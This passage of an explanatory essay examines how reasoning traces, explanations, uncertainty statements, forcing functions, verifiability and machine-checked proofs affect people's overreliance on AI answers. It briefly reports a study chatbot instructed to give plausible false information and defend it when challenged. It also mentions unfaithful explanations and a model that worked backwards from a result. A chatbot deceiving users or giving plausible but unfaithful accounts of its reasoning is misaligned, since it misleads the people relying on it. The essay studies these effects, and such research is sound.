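Palod and colleagues report recall, which is the acceptance rate for right answers, and accuracy, the share of all judgments that were correct. Because half of the answers were wrong, the acceptance rate for wrong answers follows from these two figures:

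accuracy = (acceptance of right answers + 1 − acceptance of wrong answers) / 2

acceptance of wrong answers = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

With the answer alone, recall was 60.9% and accuracy 53.8%, so people accepted 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or 53%, of the wrong answers. The same calculation for each condition gives:

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
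| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

(Palod and colleagues also give the two rates directly elsewhere in the paper. Those figures differ from these by up to about one and a half points.)

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance regardless of whether the answer is right. The figures don't support this for traces. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. It also tied with the two-sided explanation for the highest accuracy, at 60.4%. Even the one-sided explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right answers and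 acceptance of wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues base part of their case on *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, but their own table has it highest with the answer alone:

| Condition | False trust |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% |
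| Reasoning trace | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% |

A footnote attributes the high figure for the answer alone to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation. That may well be true, but if so, the explanations gave participants some of the information they lacked.

The study's significance tests compare every condition with the two-sided explanation, so none compares the trace with the answer alone. A rough calculation from the published rates, treating every judgment as independent, puts the trace's effect on right answers at 15 points, with a margin of error of about 13. The gap between the two rates widened by about 13 to 15 points, with a margin of error of about 19. The study is therefore too small to show whether traces inform people.

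Two of the tests on people's judgments were significant. People judged more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). These are the best-supported findings, though neither would remain significant after a strict correction for all twelve comparisons. The two-sided explanation did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers compared with either the trace or the answer alone.

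Participants said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, but only 56.5% of the traces. Yet DeepSeek-V3 had written the one-sided explanations from the question and R1's answer, without R1's trace, so they contained no record of how R1 had reached the answer. Participants thus gave the best ratings to the explanations least connected to R1's reasoning, and they accepted the most wrong answers when they read them. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about explanations like these, which are plausible but not faithful.

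A trace that seemed unhelpful could still be useful as a warning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A muddled or rambling trace may make people suspicious, often rightly. A summary may remove that warning, which could be why it widened the gap less than the trace did, although the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

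### Signs of overreliance in what people do

Experiments like these can measure overreliance because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In everyday use nobody does, so it would help to be able to detect overreliance on a chatbot from people's behaviour. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in records of clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting.

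The researchers had 77 people rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen using a chatbot based on GPT-4. They had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it if anyone objected. They measured overreliance in the summary and the travel plan by how many planted errors remained in the finished work. For the ranking task, they compared performance with and without the chatbot.

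Software then cut the records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Five patterns were associated with high or low overreliance:

- Copying: when planning the trip, people with high overreliance pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- Reading first: people with low overreliance often began by scrolling through the task itself before they turned to the chatbot.
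- Going back and forth: in the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot's reply for each item. Others read the reply once and then did the ranking themselves.
- Editing: people with low overreliance made small changes at specific places in their summaries, while those with high overreliance moved around the page more roughly and pasted long passages at the end.
- Hesitating: some people with high overreliance paused for a long time and then questioned the chatbot, but accepted its answer in the end.

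The last pattern shows that doubt alone did not protect people. When they asked the chatbot to settle their doubts, it gave a convincing false justification. The researchers had instructed it to do this, and an ordinary chatbot might have corrected itself instead.

The signs are not yet reliable enough to diagnose an individual. Most of them appeared in only one of the three tasks, and the hesitation pattern came from nine people. Being in a hurry might make someone both paste more and check less, so discouraging pasting might not change how many errors they accept. The scores also measure only how often people accepted wrong answers, not how often they accepted right ones. If the chatbot had been right, pasting whole paragraphs would have produced good work quickly, and the person who reworked every sentence might have introduced mistakes. Liu and colleagues hope that software will eventually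 detect such patterns as people work and intervene only when necessary, but it would interrupt some people who were right to accept the answer.

### Remedies and their costs

Two-sided explanations had the lowest acceptance rate for wrong answers in the exam study, but people also accepted fewer right answers than with the trace (68% against 76%). Which is better depends on how often the model is right. If the rates stayed the same, these would be the shares of correct judgments:

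| How often the model is right | With the trace | With the two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% |

Acceptance rates would probably change as people learned that a model was usually right. Still, the advantage of showing arguments on both sides is likely to shrink as models improve, unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. If a model is right 90% of the time, accepting every answer would work better than either approach.

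Arguments against an answer are also easy to produce when the answer is correct. In one example from Palod and colleagues, R1 solved an integral correctly, but the argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether R1 made any of them. The warfarin user could be harmed by believing a fluent argument against correct advice, such as one that mentions people who take both drugs without trouble.

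Another remedy is for the model to state its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues collected people's reactions to explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then simulated a chatbot that conveys its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

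But their decisions did not become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer, and few knew the subject. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Knowing it is doubtful is more useful to someone who can ask a pharmacist or put off taking the tablet, but participants in the experiment could do neither.

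Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first or give a reason why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which these functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome, which makes them harder to keep in a product that people can stop using.

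The benefit isn't certain either. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that some studies found these prompts could worsen automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion, and mentions doctors with "alert fatigue". The prompts also assume that people know enough to assess the advice. A nurse who has to predict the advice on ibuprofen before reading it may notice a mistake, but a patient who has never heard of the interaction can only guess.

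### Checking an answer instead of tracing it

These remedies are meant to make people more careful, but careful people still need a way to check whether an answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. The paper focuses on complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone.

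In the main example, an AI system says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Because the person can easily catch the system's mistakes, the two together can do better than either alone, even if the system makes more mistakes than the person.

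Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions seem hard to find but are easy to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match can take a very long search, but checking a colouring takes only one look at each connection. A failed check may not settle the question, though. A valid route proves that a maze has a solution, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

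They support the argument with a table of 29 experimental results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

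The table fits Fok and Weld's theory well, but it is not an independent test of it. They decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and the studies also differed in many other ways. Some of their decisions about verification look difficult. For questions about long documents, they classed a written rationale as no help in one study, but a rationale that people could interact with as helpful in a similar one.

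The theory explains why sources helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues when explanations did not. The explanations added more claims from the same chatbot, while the sources gave people an easy way to check its claims. Contradictions helped for a similar reason, because anyone could compare 213 million with two thirds of 430 million. The theory also fits the study by Lim and colleagues, in which plain step-by-step reasoning performed well and people could test each line against the one before.

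The cost of a check matters because people have to decide whether to make one. As a rule of thumb, checking is worthwhile if

cost of the check < chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of acting on the error

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of errors, and acting on an error would waste ten hours. Checking would then save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. An explanation that cuts the time needed to check from an hour to ten minutes makes checking worthwhile. One that only makes the answer sound better discourages checking, because users then underestimate the chance that the answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect with wrong answers that had no sources. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65.3% of these answers when they came without an explanation, and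 about 27.6% when they came with one.

Fok and Weld even call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to these decisions. That seems right for a single decision that can be checked, since the person in the maze doesn't care how the system found the route. But Fok and Weld acknowledge that the answers to most tasks can't be easily verified, whatever the explanation, and they limit their argument to decisions about individual cases. Someone who needs a model to keep giving good advice, like the hospital that revises its prescribing guideline, still needs a faithful account of how the model produces it.

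### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has the easiest and most thorough check, a program called a proof checker. It tests every step of a proof, written in a formal language, against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, whether the model reasoned its way to the proof, copied it from its training data or worked backwards from the result, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the cosine. People can accept the theorem without trusting or even reading the model's reasoning trace.

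A proof can pass the check and still prove the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital wants software that warns about dangerous drug combinations, and a model supplies a program with a machine-checked proof that it never approves a combination on a given list. The proof would be correct even if the program approved nothing at all, or if the list left out ibuprofen. Someone who knows about drugs still has to decide what the theorem should say and whether the list is complete.

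A correct proof also doesn't guarantee understanding. It may run to thousands of formal steps without giving a mathematician any idea why the theorem is true or where else the method might work. Someone who only wants to use the theorem doesn't need that understanding, but a mathematician trying to prove the next one may have to study the proof for months, and would welcome an honest account of how the model found it.
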